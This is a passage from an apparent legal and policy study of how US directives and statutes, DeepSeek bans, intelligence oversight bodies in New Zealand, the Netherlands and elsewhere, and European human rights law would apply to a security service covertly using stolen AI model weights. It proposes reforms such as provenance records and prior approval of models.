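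For a covert model, the obvious ground for a waiver would have been "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Someone would still have had to sign the explanation, and the agency's privacy officers would have included the waiver in their own reports. That is much more paperwork than the EU AI Act requires of an exempt intelligence service. But all of it stayed within the executive branch, apart from the published totals and some reporting by the privacy officers.

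### What remained in December 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". That phrase almost certainly includes the framework, which existed to carry out a section of the earlier memorandum. Policies that agencies had written under the framework may have lasted longer, because the new memorandum requires agencies to update their policies after they receive new guidance.

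The new guidance was due within 90 days, by early September. The Committee on National Security Systems, which brings together the departments and agencies that run such systems, was to write an AI governance policy with the White House budget office. The policy was to include reporting requirements and, where appropriate, follow the rules for civilian agencies. A classified annex was due by the same date. As of early December 2026, neither document seems to have a public version. Both may exist, and the governance policy may be stricter than the framework. Schwab and colleagues describe this problem, which here arises in a country that had published its earlier rules.

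The memorandum itself is in force, but it sets principles more than procedures. Agencies must ensure that all the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and operates lawfully. They may not use AI for unlawful surveillance or to censor free speech. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for meeting these obligations. The public text contains no list of high-impact uses, no inventory and no requirement to publish the number of waivers.

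None of the principles concerns a model's origin. The memorandum directs agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI and allows them to develop their own where commercial products are unsuitable, but it does not mention models obtained in other ways. One of its main requirements is that agencies ensure no company or adversary can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. A stolen copy on a classified network would have an advantage under this requirement because its developer could not disable or change it, although the agency would still have to rule out a hidden backdoor.

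The memorandum also allows waivers, but for a different purpose. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and agency heads may waive this requirement for up to a year. They must report each waiver to two presidential advisers within 30 days. A security service that has stolen a model has no contract to end, so neither the requirement nor the waiver applies.

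Under another provision, the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the American intelligence agencies, must give priority to collecting and analysing foreign AI technologies that threaten the United States. The memorandum's definition of the AI "technology stack" includes models. Intelligence agencies also collect published papers and buy products, so the provision does not order anyone to steal weights. But an officer who proposed copying a rival's model could cite it, and a lawyer might find it hard to say that the operation was contrary to policy. The provision covers studying foreign models but does not mention relying on them for daily work.

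If an agency did adopt the model, other agencies might learn of it through ordinary sharing. The memorandum calls for AI tools to be available across the national security agencies where possible, and for joint exchanges of data and models. A good translation model would be a natural candidate, and engineers at each agency that received it might wonder where it came from. An agency worried about this could keep the model to itself.

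Cybersecurity inspectors could also discover covert use of a foreign model. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* sets out who oversees the security of national security systems. The committee and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who acts as "National Manager", both have a role. The NSA has expertise and clearance that a civilian regulator lacks, but it is also an intelligence agency that might want to run a stolen model itself. In that case, its own director would be one of the main people responsible for checking the system.

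Experts disagree about how much the change of memorandum matters. The American privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), regards the commitments to civil liberties as lip service. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, are more positive. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change and supports holding commanders responsible for AI, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the policy. Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, considers the demand for testing and control precise.

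Both readings can be right, because the two memoranda state similar general principles but the procedures for applying them are no longer public. Those procedures matter more for a covert model. A duty to review every use might bring a stolen model to someone's attention, while an instruction to "use AI lawfully" would not.

### What Congress has added

Congress has begun to set AI rules for intelligence agencies by statute, which a president cannot rescind. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (US Congress, 2025), the annual defence law, includes four sections on these agencies' use of AI. In *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (2025), Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, welcomes them as confirmation that the executive does not govern national security AI alone, but calls them threadbare compared with the 2024 framework.

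Section 6602 requires agency heads to track and evaluate the AI their agencies procure or develop, using criteria that include safety, lawfulness and trustworthiness. An agency that uses a stolen model has not procured it in the usual sense and, as under the EU AI Act, has probably developed only the analysis system around it. An evaluation of that system's lawfulness should include the model inside it, but a reluctant agency could argue that the section covers only how the system performs.

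Section 6603 calls for testing standards for publicly available models that agencies host in classified environments. Toh gives ChatGPT and Gemini as examples of such models. The section might apply to a stolen model if the company it came from already sold the public access to it, but it would fit an unreleased model much less well. In either case, testing how a model performs does not require anyone to ask whether its developer agreed to its use.

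The defence law also requires the Pentagon to draw up guidelines for evaluating AI models it is considering. According to *AI Supply Chain and Security*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, these will include requirements to document how a model was developed. It would be hard to meet them with a stolen model unless the thieves had also taken the developer's internal records. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, doubts that the Pentagon will apply its AI assessment framework as cautiously as the statute suggests. The department's leadership has set up a "Barrier Removal Board" to deal with anything that slows the adoption of AI.

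The next intelligence bill would go further. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence approved its version in May 2026, and the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) explains each section. The bill is written for the intelligence agencies, unlike a general AI law with a national security exclusion. The Director of National Intelligence would have to tell the congressional intelligence committees about any novel use of AI before an agency deployed it. This would be the most useful provision for detecting a stolen model, but its effect depends heavily on how "novel" is interpreted. Translation by a language model is already routine, and an agency might not regard an unusual source for the model as a new use.

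Another section would remove from intelligence networks any AI system found to have generated child sexual abuse material or intimate images of adults without their consent, unless the agency added safeguards or the model's provider fixed the fault. A provider would have no reason to fix a stolen copy it did not know about, so an agency using one would need its own safeguards. The section does not address theft, but it would show that Congress can order a particular kind of model off a classified network, and a rule against models without a lawful source would need no greater legal power.

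Nguyen wants Congress to put the main parts of the June memorandum into law, including its accountability rules and the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance. That would protect those parts from the next president. It would not by itself make it unlawful to use a stolen model, since the memorandum contains no rule on stolen models.

### Bans on foreign models

Congress has barred defence and intelligence agencies from using AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. The restrictions appear in two sections of the 2026 defence law, and the difference in their wording matters for a stolen copy of a model.

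The Pentagon's ban is in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. It gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days from the law's enactment in December 2025 to require the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices. The term means any AI developed by DeepSeek, its parent company High Flyer, or businesses linked to High Flyer, including any in which High Flyer holds at least a 20% stake. Contractors may not use such AI in their work for the department either.

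The definition depends on who developed the AI, not on who hosts it or how the user obtained it. The ban would apply if the NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department, copied an unreleased DeepSeek model and ran it on a computer with no outside connection, just as it would if the NSA downloaded a model from DeepSeek's public page. If the NSA retrained the model extensively, it could argue that it had become the developer, although the ban also covers "successor" AI that DeepSeek develops. The NSA would have a stronger argument if it trained a new model on DeepSeek's outputs.

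The ban for intelligence agencies, in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, is narrower in this respect. It requires the Director of National Intelligence to write standards for removing "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from national security systems, including those that contractors run. A file of weights inside software that an agency wrote may not count as the DeepSeek application, although the Director could write the standards broadly enough to include it. The Central Intelligence Agency, which is not part of the Pentagon, might therefore be free to run a stolen DeepSeek model that the NSA would need special permission to use.

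Both bans are narrower than some summaries suggest. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes section 1532 as also prohibiting systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and Freshfields includes companies based in those countries in its definition of banned AI. The statute, however, only requires the Secretary to consider issuing guidance against other companies in this wider group that pose a national security risk. If the Secretary issues none, the Pentagon can use a model stolen from a different Chinese developer without breaching the ban. Neither section covers a stolen French model.

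The pending intelligence bill would extend the section 6604 ban to any product or service from Chinese entities on three US government lists, such as the list of Chinese military companies. The word "product" fits a model better than "application" does, but it is unclear whether a stolen model is a product "from" a company that never supplied it. The bill would also require a security assessment before agencies procured certain Chinese technology, but stealing a model would not normally count as procurement.

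### What the bans protect

These laws protect the American government from foreign suppliers. Freshfields traces them to earlier defence laws that removed equipment linked to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. The risks are that users of DeepSeek's online service send data to a foreign company and that a model from a hostile country may contain hidden flaws. The laws do not protect foreign developers from the American government. If DeepSeek complained that an American agency had stolen its model, section 1532 would call for the agency to delete the model on the grounds that DeepSeek is untrustworthy.

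Running the model offline would keep data from reaching the developer, but a backdoor could still make the model give false answers when a prompt contained a certain phrase. A stolen copy might be less likely to contain a trap aimed at American users than one the developer had prepared for release, but a developer that expected the theft could have left a doctored copy to be found. An agency would therefore have reason to examine a stolen model closely even if the law did not require it.

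According to Freshfields, a new Pentagon security framework must address risks including "unintended exposure or theft" of AI systems. The framework covers the department's own systems and those of its suppliers. None of the risks Freshfields lists involves the department receiving a stolen model.

The bans have an enforcement mechanism for contractors that they lack for the agencies themselves. Freshfields expects that companies will have to certify their compliance, and a false certificate could expose them to a claim under the False Claims Act, the main American law against defrauding the government. A company that secretly ran a DeepSeek model on a Pentagon contract would therefore take a serious legal risk. If the agency itself had asked the company to run the model, it would be much harder to argue that the company had deceived the government, though the company would want a copy of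 the waiver as evidence.

The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers case by case for research, for testing and analysis that national security requires, for counterterrorism, counterintelligence and other operational military activities, or for "mission critical functions". These categories cover nearly everything an intelligence agency might do with a stolen model. The Secretary must take whatever steps seem necessary to reduce the risks. Section 1532 does not require anyone to tell Congress about a waiver, although, as Toh notes, another section of the same law now requires the department to report to the defence committees when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons.

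Under section 6604, the Director of National Intelligence writes the standards, including the exceptions. The law requires an exception for "national security purposes". Because the rule applies to national security systems, a broad reading of this exception would cover everything the agencies do. The standards must also set out how agencies should limit the risks when they rely on it, so some control would remain, but it would concern security rather than the right to use the model.

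Even with generous waivers, the ban could bring a stolen model to the attention of someone outside the NSA, although the theft is legally irrelevant. To obtain a waiver under section 1532, the NSA would have to tell the Secretary's office which developer's model it wanted to run and why. If the model was one that DeepSeek had never released, the office would then ask how the NSA had got it. This applies only to models from the developers on the list.

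A European government could ban foreign models in the same way, but a ban on Chinese models would not help in the in-house case, where the stolen model is American. For that case, the government would need a rule about how agencies obtain models, such as requiring them to keep proof of a licence or a lawful download for each one.

### Whether internal rules can replace regulation

Governments that exempt their security services from AI law can argue that internal rules control those services' use of AI better. The American framework of 2024 is good evidence for this. It applied to AI based on how it was used rather than whether it was sold, it covered contractors, and it banned things that intelligence agencies might actually do. The officials who applied it had security clearances and could order a system's removal without having to prove to a court that they had jurisdiction. Nguyen makes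 a related point in favour of the 2026 memorandum, which makes the commanders and agency leaders who already have authority over the systems accountable for them.

The objection is that the executive can write, waive and hide such rules. The American record supports each part of this objection. The table compares the four main instruments.

| Rule | Written by | Who can make exceptions | What the published text requires to be made public about exceptions |
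|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 framework (rescinded) | White House | Chief AI officer of each agency, for safeguards on high-impact uses | Yearly number of waivers |
| 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11 | White House | Agency heads, for contracts they would otherwise have to end | Nothing |
| Section 1532, defence | Congress | Secretary of Defense | Nothing |
| Section 6604, intelligence | Congress, with standards by the Director of National Intelligence | The Director, through the standards | Nothing |

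The framework lasted about nineteen months before one sentence in a new memorandum removed it. Toh had already said that the framework's waivers gave agencies sweeping discretion. Both the 2024 and 2026 memoranda provide for classified annexes, and the framework and the 2026 memorandum each state that they create no rights enforceable against the government. So a foreign developer that learned of the theft could not have asked an American court to apply either document.

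Secrecy and flexibility are sometimes justified. An agency that published a list of its analysis tools would help the people it watches. A rigid ban could also stop it from testing a dangerous foreign model, so the waiver for research and testing in section 1532 is sensible. The problem is that the same few people approve the operation, decide on the exception and control what others learn about it.

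Party control over the Chinese security services has the same weakness. But because the American rules were published, staff could cite them when reporting a concern, and outsiders could see when they had changed. Toh and EPIC could read and criticise them, which nobody outside the Chinese government could do with a secret Party directive.

As a statute, Section 1532 will outlast a change of president, but one official can waive it without telling Congress. The rescinded framework at least required a public count of waivers. For covert use of a stolen model, whether the rule is a law or a directive matters less than whether someone outside the chain of command must learn of each exception and can question it.

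## Intelligence oversight bodies and what they may examine

The domestic authority most likely to find a stolen model inside a security service is an oversight body, which may be a committee, a commissioner or an inspector-general. But the body needs a reason to look and a rule to judge the model by, and intelligence laws mostly deal with intrusions on people rather than with software.

### What starts a review

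Oversight often begins when an agency wants to intrude on someone's privacy, for example by tapping a phone or hacking a computer. The agency may need a warrant, and in some countries an independent reviewer checks the request first. A complaint can also start a review, usually from someone who thinks an agency has spied on them. Neither warrants nor complaints have much to do with which program an analyst uses to read the material collected.

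*NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026) is a public summary of a classified review, written by New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security. It explains that New Zealand's intelligence law does not expressly address AI, so whether a use is lawful depends on what the agency does with it. An agency needs no authorisation to try out a tool on dummy data, because that activity is lawful anyway. An agency that uses AI to help with covert surveillance in a private place needs a warrant, but the warrant authorises the intrusion, "not the use of AI as such".

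Suppose an agency intercepts messages under a valid warrant and translates them with a licensed model, then replaces that model with a stolen one. The interception has not changed, so on Horsley's account the agency would not need a new warrant. Whoever approved the interception would have no occasion to hear about the model.

Most oversight bodies can also open an inquiry on their own initiative, without an intrusion to prompt it. Horsley, for example, chose AI as a subject. In the Netherlands, the CTIVD, the committee that reviews the country's two intelligence services, has far-reaching powers to investigate whether the services act lawfully in any part of their work, including the software they run.

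The inspector's difficulty is in naming a provision that the service broke by using the model. Broad standards help a little. Horsley considers the propriety of what agencies do as well as its legality, and running a model stolen from a company in a friendly country could be improper even if no statute forbids it. The CTIVD tests lawfulness, but Dutch law requires the services to process data properly and carefully, which leaves some room to argue that using such a model is unlawful.

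### New Zealand's AI review

The first part of Horsley's review, a research report published in August 2024, described AI rules in New Zealand and abroad, how intelligence agencies might use AI, and the problems this creates for oversight. The second part, which is classified, examined actual and planned use by the country's security service, the NZSIS, and its signals intelligence agency, the GCSB. It covered how the agencies assess, approve and deploy AI systems, what the systems are, and how internal controls work. The public summary, from June 2026, leaves out technical capabilities and operations.

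The findings were mostly favourable. Neither agency let AI make decisions or relied on its output to make them. They used it to speed up slow work, such as sorting large or unstructured collections of data for people to analyse, and staff seemed to understand that a human had to check the results. The service in the in-house case uses the stolen model in a similar way, which suggests that an oversight body can examine such a system in detail if it knows the system exists.

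Horsley was less satisfied with the records. Guidance on AI tools was spread across the agencies' document systems, and some of the paperwork did not describe the risks well. Horsley wanted an authoritative, up-to-date and easily found source of information on each tool. The agencies have set up a group of technical, legal and other experts. Its tasks include building a central repository of the systems in use and reporting to the inspector-general's office and others.

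The review could have covered where models came from, because approving a system normally involves asking about its origin. New Zealand's guidance on AI for the public sector, from which the agencies are not exempt, also stresses procurement and security risks. The public summary contains no finding on any model's origin. The classified report may contain one, and its absence from the summary is no reason to suspect the agencies of wrongdoing. Still, nothing in the summary suggests that an agency must prove it has a right to the models it runs.

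### The Dutch reports on bulk data and AI

The CTIVD published two relevant reports in 2026. *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (report number 84) covers how the general intelligence and security service (AIVD) and its military counterpart (MIVD) process bulk datasets. These are large collections of data, mostly about people and organisations that the services are not investigating and never will.

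The committee studied what the services did with such data after acquiring it. It searched the services' systems, read internal policies and requests for permission, questioned staff, and checked in detail a sample of datasets chosen by risk. It left out acquisition, data from bulk interception, and sharing with foreign services. Its earlier reports had covered some of these topics.

The committee found serious weaknesses. More and more departments were working with bulk data, and nobody had central control. Some staff had access to sensitive datasets without authorisation or after their authorisation had ended. The logs recorded who had queried which data, but often not whether that person was entitled to at the time. The committee found no sign of improper use in the datasets it examined closely, and the services had discovered and reported most of the access incidents themselves.

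The committee found that some departments used bulk datasets "in support of" the services' tasks, rather than for intelligence itself, without applying the usual rules on access and retention. It found no legal basis for treating this work differently and declared it unlawful. The committee's examples of such support include improving "models or applications". The digital rights group Bits of Freedom concludes in *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven't gotten their processes in* that the services appear to be training their own AI on people's data. That reading is plausible, but "models or applications" could also cover simpler software.

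In their response, AIVD and MIVD's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026), the responsible ministers agreed that the practice lacked a legal basis, but said that the datasets were mainly technical, contained few personal data and did not go to intelligence teams in bulk. They promised to address this in a revision of the intelligence law and wanted to discuss with the committee what to do until then, so the finding of unlawfulness did not stop the practice immediately.

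The finding shows that an oversight body can examine AI through the data that goes into it, and may not accept the argument that the AI is only a tool. But the committee's rules for bulk datasets apply only to collections that include personal data. Although a model may have memorised some personal details from its training, its weights do not much resemble a bulk dataset, and the committee has not said it would treat them as one.

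The services have also acquired leaked company data, which is the nearest published parallel to stolen model weights. Interface's *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), a study by a European think tank, cites a 2024 CTIVD report on several datasets. Most held tens of millions of records, and most came from the internal systems of companies and institutions. Report 84 explains that such data may have been stolen in a hack and then offered for sale. The committee did not regard that as a bar to using it, but objected that the services sometimes classed leaked data as "publicly accessible", which can loosen the rules on access even though the people concerned never chose to publish anything.

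An earlier report, CTIVD's *Toezichtsrapport over het verwerven van door derden op internet aangeboden bulkdatasets* (2017), found one acquisition of data offered online unlawful because someone at too low a level had approved it. These cases suggest that if a service bought model weights from a criminal broker, the committee would probably ask who approved the purchase and whose privacy was at stake, and would be much less concerned with the company's loss.

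The second report of 2026, number 86, is about automated data analysis and AI. In its announcement, *Gebruik van AI neemt toe, beheersing en grip blijven achter* (2026), CTIVD says that both services are developing and applying AI faster than they are putting rules, safeguards and staff knowledge in place for it. The services use AI to summarise texts and map networks, among other things, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch watchdog warns intelligence services AIVD and MIVD are not fully in* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *CTIVD* (2026) reports that they also have too little insight into the AI that their own staff develop and use.

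That last finding may matter most when a service uses a stolen model. If a service's leaders cannot say which AI systems its departments run, they cannot give an inspector a complete list. A department could adopt weights from a dubious source without the director knowing, and a director who did know could more easily leave that system off a list that everyone expects to be incomplete. The ministers' letter, AIVD and MIVD's *Beleidsreactie van de CTIVD op rapport nr. 86* (2026), describes the study as exploratory, so the study was not a check of every system.

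### Canada, Britain and the United States

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) is examining the use and governance of AI across national security and intelligence work. The project page, *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), listed review 25-13 as in progress in December 2025, and no findings appear to be public a year later. Like Horsley's review, it focuses on the technology, so it is more likely to cover models than an audit of warrants would be.

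In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office inspects how the intelligence agencies use powers such as interception, hacking and holding bulk personal data. Its judicial commissioners must approve most warrants after a minister has signed them. Ministers can authorise some operations abroad under an older law without that approval, so a British break-in at an American laboratory might go ahead without an independent check, though the office could still examine the authorisation afterwards.

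American intelligence agencies must keep the intelligence committees of the House and Senate "fully and currently informed" of their activities. The committees control budgets and can write laws, which makes them stronger than most oversight bodies once they know about a programme. But they depend heavily on what agencies decide is significant enough to report, and an agency may not think a new translation tool qualifies.

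Inspectors general work inside the American agencies, with access to classified systems and to staff who want to report misconduct. They can recommend changes but not order them. The CIA director can stop an investigation by the agency's inspector general to protect vital national security interests, but must then explain the decision to the congressional committees. An inspector general can assess an agency against any internal directive on AI, but loses that standard if the president rescinds the directive.

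The United States also has the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes. According to Interface, it has lacked a quorum since February 2025 and cannot approve new oversight projects, though its staff can continue earlier ones and publish reports. The vacant seats have left the board much less able to use the legal powers it still has.

### What a survey on bought data suggests

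No published survey of oversight bodies covers stolen AI models, but Interface asked these bodies about a similar issue, personal data that agencies buy from commercial sellers. It invited practitioners from eleven democracies in Europe and North America to a workshop at the Council of Europe in May 2025. Ten delegations also answered a written questionnaire, though some skipped questions. Interface does not say which body gave which answer.

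| Question to the oversight bodies | Answers |
|---|---|
| Must the agency or government tell you before it signs a contract? | One yes, the rest no |
| Does your mandate cover the period before a contract? | Half yes, half no |
| Must agencies keep an inventory of all the databases they use? | Six yes, two no |
| Can you see the logs of how agencies process bought data? | Nine yes, one only by requesting copies for an approved project |
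| Do you have a full overview of data sent to companies for processing? | Two yes, six no |
| Do you have a sufficient overview of bought data passed to other authorities, at home or abroad? | Three yes, four no |

Interface's summary says that no delegation has a binding power to delay or block a contract. The detailed chapter says "almost all" lack one, but the only partial exception it describes is a body that can review existing contracts and recommend that the agency change or end them. Only two countries involve an independent body in approving any purchases beforehand. The countries covered have some of the world's most developed intelligence oversight, so oversight elsewhere is probably weaker on average.

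Oversight bodies that do not hear about purchases of AI models are in some ways even less likely to hear about thefts. Several delegations said that contracts help them work out what an agency is doing and where to look next, and a stolen model has no contract. Even a new law requiring agencies to report every contract in advance would not reveal the theft.

But a theft can be more visible to an overseer than a purchase. If a service hacks the developer, many countries treat the hack as a serious intrusion that needs approval, whereas buying data may need none. In the Netherlands, the CTIVD explains, most of the services' special powers require a minister's permission, a prior check by an independent committee called the TIB, or both. Hacking is one of these powers. The services collect data from informants, commercial sellers and foreign services under a general power with lighter rules.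 The comparison with purchases therefore works best when a service got the weights from an ally or a broker, and it could mislead if the service stole them itself.

The survey also covers acquisition more fully than later use. Nine of the ten delegations can see logs, and eight have investigated policies or laws on acquiring commercial data. An inspector who missed a model's acquisition could still find it in use. Access to logs is not always enough, however. One delegation had no tool to analyse the logs it received. Another could require the agencies to supply such a tool, but received one it considered inadequate.

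Oversight bodies may also leave their powers unused. Seven delegations said they are allowed to inspect how agencies share bought data with partners, but none reported having done so. A body that does object may get only part of what it wants. Norway's oversight committee repeatedly criticised the country's intelligence service for buying metadata without a clear legal basis, and the defence ministry eventually responded by applying the same procedures as for openly available information.

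### Inspecting the in-house case

Suppose the service in the in-house case is Dutch, and the CTIVD decides to study how it translates and summarises intercepted messages. Dutch law is a good example because the CTIVD has published a lot about its methods and its access is about as good as an inspector can hope for.

The inspectors would first ask for a list of AI systems. Report 84 shows how such a list can fail. Staff had to judge for themselves whether a dataset might be a bulk dataset and, if so, register it with a specialist team. Some older datasets, especially at the MIVD, followed other procedures. One reason was compartmentalisation, which restricts secrets to the few people who need them. A service would probably compartmentalise a model stolen from an American company.

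The inspectors can search the systems, so they do not have to rely on the list. During the bulk data study, it emerged that the MIVD was unlawfully storing data that nobody was managing. The committee could not establish which datasets were involved, and the MIVD destroyed the data before the study ended. A frontier model would be harder to overlook, because its weights take up terabytes and it needs many expensive processors to run. Logs would show which analysts used it and when, but not necessarily who had made it.

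Missing paperwork could be the best clue that a model was stolen, because the service would have no contract, supplier's documentation or licence terms for it. An inspector who asked for proof of origin for every model would notice, but nothing in Dutch intelligence law clearly requires the service to have such proof. The service could also describe the system as an adapted open-weight model. To test that claim, the inspector would need a technical colleague who could compare the file's structure and output with those of the open model.

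The inspectors might well ask how the model was tested before they asked where it came from. The legal duty of careful processing includes keeping data accurate and up to date, because unreliable data makes unreliable intelligence. Inspectors could therefore ask how often the model mistranslates a message and who checks its translations. The services must also protect their data against loss and unauthorised use, so an inspector could ask whether anyone had looked for a backdoor in the model. If the service said it had no test reports from the developer, the inspectors would then ask why.

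Once the inspectors knew the model was stolen, the legal position would depend on how the service had obtained it. If the service had hacked the developer, the inspectors should find a request for permission. Dutch law allows the services to use a power only if this is necessary, proportionate and the least intrusive means available. The last condition would be hard to meet, because a licence or an open-weight model might have served the same purpose without a break-in. The TIB might have refused the request for that reason, or the service might have presented the operation as research into foreign technology and then kept the weights for daily use. The inspectors could compare the purpose stated in the request with how the analysts were using the model.

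The service might also have trouble keeping the weights. Article 27 of the Dutch intelligence law requires the services to assess data obtained with a special power for relevance to their investigations as soon as possible, and within 18 months at most. They must destroy whatever is not relevant. The article is aimed at information about people and events, and the service would argue that a model useful in every investigation is relevant to all of them. The inspectors could answer that a model is a tool rather than evidence, and that the committee has already refused to exempt data used "in support" from these rules. Either side could win, because no Dutch authority appears to have ruled on weights.

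If an allied agency had supplied the weights, there would be no hacking request and Article 27 would not apply. The inspectors might not be allowed to examine the exchange either. One delegation in Interface's survey said its oversight body has open access except in certain cases of cooperation with foreign partners. The service would then be in a stronger legal position than if it had stolen the model itself, although the developer would have lost just as much.

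The CTIVD's ordinary reports contain recommendations, which ministers can decline. The ministers accepted most of those in report 84 but declined to create a framework for judging several bulk datasets together, because they thought the rules required a separate assessment of each one. They could also decline a recommendation to delete a stolen model, and they would have a stronger motive to do so if they had approved the theft.

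The committee has some binding powers. Under a temporary law in force since July 2024, it can have a bulk dataset destroyed if a minister unlawfully extends the period for keeping it, although the minister can appeal. By June 2026 it had never formally used this power. In one case it warned a service that it was about to use it, and the service withdrew its request for an extension and kept the data no longer than the original term allowed. This suggests that a binding power can work without being formally used, but this power covers bulk datasets obtained with special powers, and a model's weights probably don't qualify.

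Complaints can also lead to binding decisions. The committee's oversight department had recommended that the services destroy certain bulk datasets, but they did not. Bits of Freedom then complained, and the separate complaints department ordered the services to destroy five sets. The Dutch government told parliament that the ruling was binding and that it would comply immediately. Someone would have to know enough about a secret model to complain about it. An analyst inside the service might, and Dutch law lets staff report suspected wrongdoing to the complaints department.

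Publicity would add little pressure. The CTIVD can put state secrets in a classified annex, as it did in its *Toezichtrapport over de inzet van virtuele agenten* (2024), and it would almost certainly put findings about a stolen American model there. Members of parliament with access to secret reports could question the minister in private. The public version might state only that the service had used a system without a sufficient legal basis.

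### Contractors, police and countries without an independent body

Inspection is harder when a contractor hosts the model, because oversight bodies can reach the service more easily than the company, while the reverse is true for AI regulators. One delegation told Interface that it cannot investigate on a third party's premises, and another expected the agencies to resist any attempt because they regard such companies as "operational territory". Only one body in the group could compel companies to help with its investigations. The others would have to rely on the service's own records of what the company does.

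In the police case, the oversight body can examine the service's decision to lend the model, but other authorities usually supervise the police. Some oversight bodies can cooperate with a data protection authority, but one practitioner explained that the authority can share what it knows while the intelligence overseer cannot pass on classified information. An inspector who found out that the police were using a stolen model might therefore be unable to tell the authority that supervises the police.

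Some countries have no independent expert body. Italy and Spain rely mainly on parliamentary committees, with judges or prosecutors approving intrusive measures. These committees can summon an intelligence chief, but they rarely have staff who can search a server. EU law does not require member states to create a body like the CTIVD, because national security remains their responsibility.

China has no such body either, so oversight there again depends on the security organ's superiors. Russian law gives prosecutors some supervision over the Federal Security Service (FSB) but excludes its methods and means, which presumably include its software.

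### How to make these bodies stronger

Prior approval would give an overseer the earliest chance to object. Interface wants lawmakers to regulate purchases of commercial data before an agency signs a contract, particularly when agencies test new technology with companies. AI models should need approval before they go into use, because a rule about contracts would miss a stolen model. This has some precedent, as a few delegations said that agencies generally have to consult them before putting an automated database into operation.

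Agencies update software constantly, so a committee that had to approve each new version of a translation tool would either delay the work or stop reading the requests. Some practitioners had the same worry about contracts and said they lacked the staff to review minor ones. A sensible compromise would require approval for a model from a new source and only notice for updates.

Oversight bodies need technical staff at least as much as legal powers. Two delegations could not evaluate how agencies test the integrity of bought data because they lacked the technical capacity to run their own tests. A body without that capacity could not tell a stolen model from an adapted open-weight one. Practitioners also suggested that agencies involve overseers earlier, when designing the tools for reading logs. Horsley similarly argues for building oversight into AI systems while agencies are starting to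 adopt them.

Bits of Freedom argues for binding oversight in the revision of the Dutch law and reports that the services want weaker oversight. The case of the five destroyed datasets supports the group's argument, since the recommendation alone had failed. Letting ministers appeal to a court, as the temporary Dutch law already does, would address much of the usual objection that ministers, unlike a committee, answer to voters for national security.

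The CTIVD recommends that the rules for keeping bulk data should depend on how deeply its use intrudes on people's rights, and no longer on how a service acquired it. This makes sense for privacy and would correct an anomaly, because data obtained under the lighter general power is often the more sensitive. But extending the principle to AI systems could make stolen models harder to challenge, because the wrong lies in how they were acquired. A stolen translation model and a licensed one would face identical rules.

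An inventory of AI models could fill that gap with little effort. Interface proposes a mandatory inventory of databases, including those on companies' servers, and New Zealand's agencies are building a repository of AI systems. Neither would help much unless each entry recorded how the agency had obtained the model. Under another Dutch recommendation, the services will now treat a dataset as not publicly accessible if they cannot establish that it was. Agencies could usefully apply a similar rule to AI models, treating any of unproven origin as unlicensed until someone shows otherwise.

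An agency has its own reasons to know where a model came from, including the risk of a backdoor, and the inspector would only be checking that it did. This responds to critics who could say that bodies meant to protect citizens' rights would be protecting foreign companies instead. A service determined to hide a stolen model could still lie, but it would have to put a false statement in an official record, and the officer who signed it would take a personal risk that nobody takes by not mentioning the model.

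## Courts, human rights law and data protection authorities

An intelligence oversight body that finds a service using a stolen model may only be able to recommend that it stop. Courts and data protection authorities can often give orders. Their powers come from human rights, privacy and transparency law, so a national security exclusion in an AI law does not remove those powers. But courts and data protection authorities mostly act for people whose rights or data the state has affected. When a service uses a stolen model to read intercepted messages, those are the people who wrote the messages.

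### What the Strasbourg Court requires

The European Convention on Human Rights binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe, including every EU country. Article 8 protects private life, the home and correspondence. A government may restrict these rights for national security, but it must be able to justify doing so. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is separate from the EU's Court of Justice, hears complaints once the national courts have dealt with them.

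The European Court of Human Rights' leading judgment on mass interception is Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom, which journalists and human rights groups brought after Edward Snowden's disclosures. According to the Court's press release on the judgment, *UK surveillance regime* (2021), states may intercept communications in bulk if they provide "end-to-end safeguards". They must assess at each stage whether the measures are necessary and proportionate. A body independent of the government must authorise the operation at the outset, and the operation must be supervised and later reviewed independently. The British system failed because a minister authorised the warrants, the applications left out the categories of search terms, and nobody had to approve search terms linked to an individual, such as an email address.

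These requirements extend to the work a stolen model would do. *Surveillance measures*, a guide by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, describes bulk interception as a process that runs from collection through search terms and examination by analysts to the use and sharing of the results. The intrusion on privacy increases as the process advances. National law must set out how a service selects, examines and uses the material. A model that translates and summarises messages does part of that examination, so the Court could ask whether the rules cover automated analysis and who checks it. It might also have to decide whether software that processes all the material intrudes as much as an analyst who reads a small selection.

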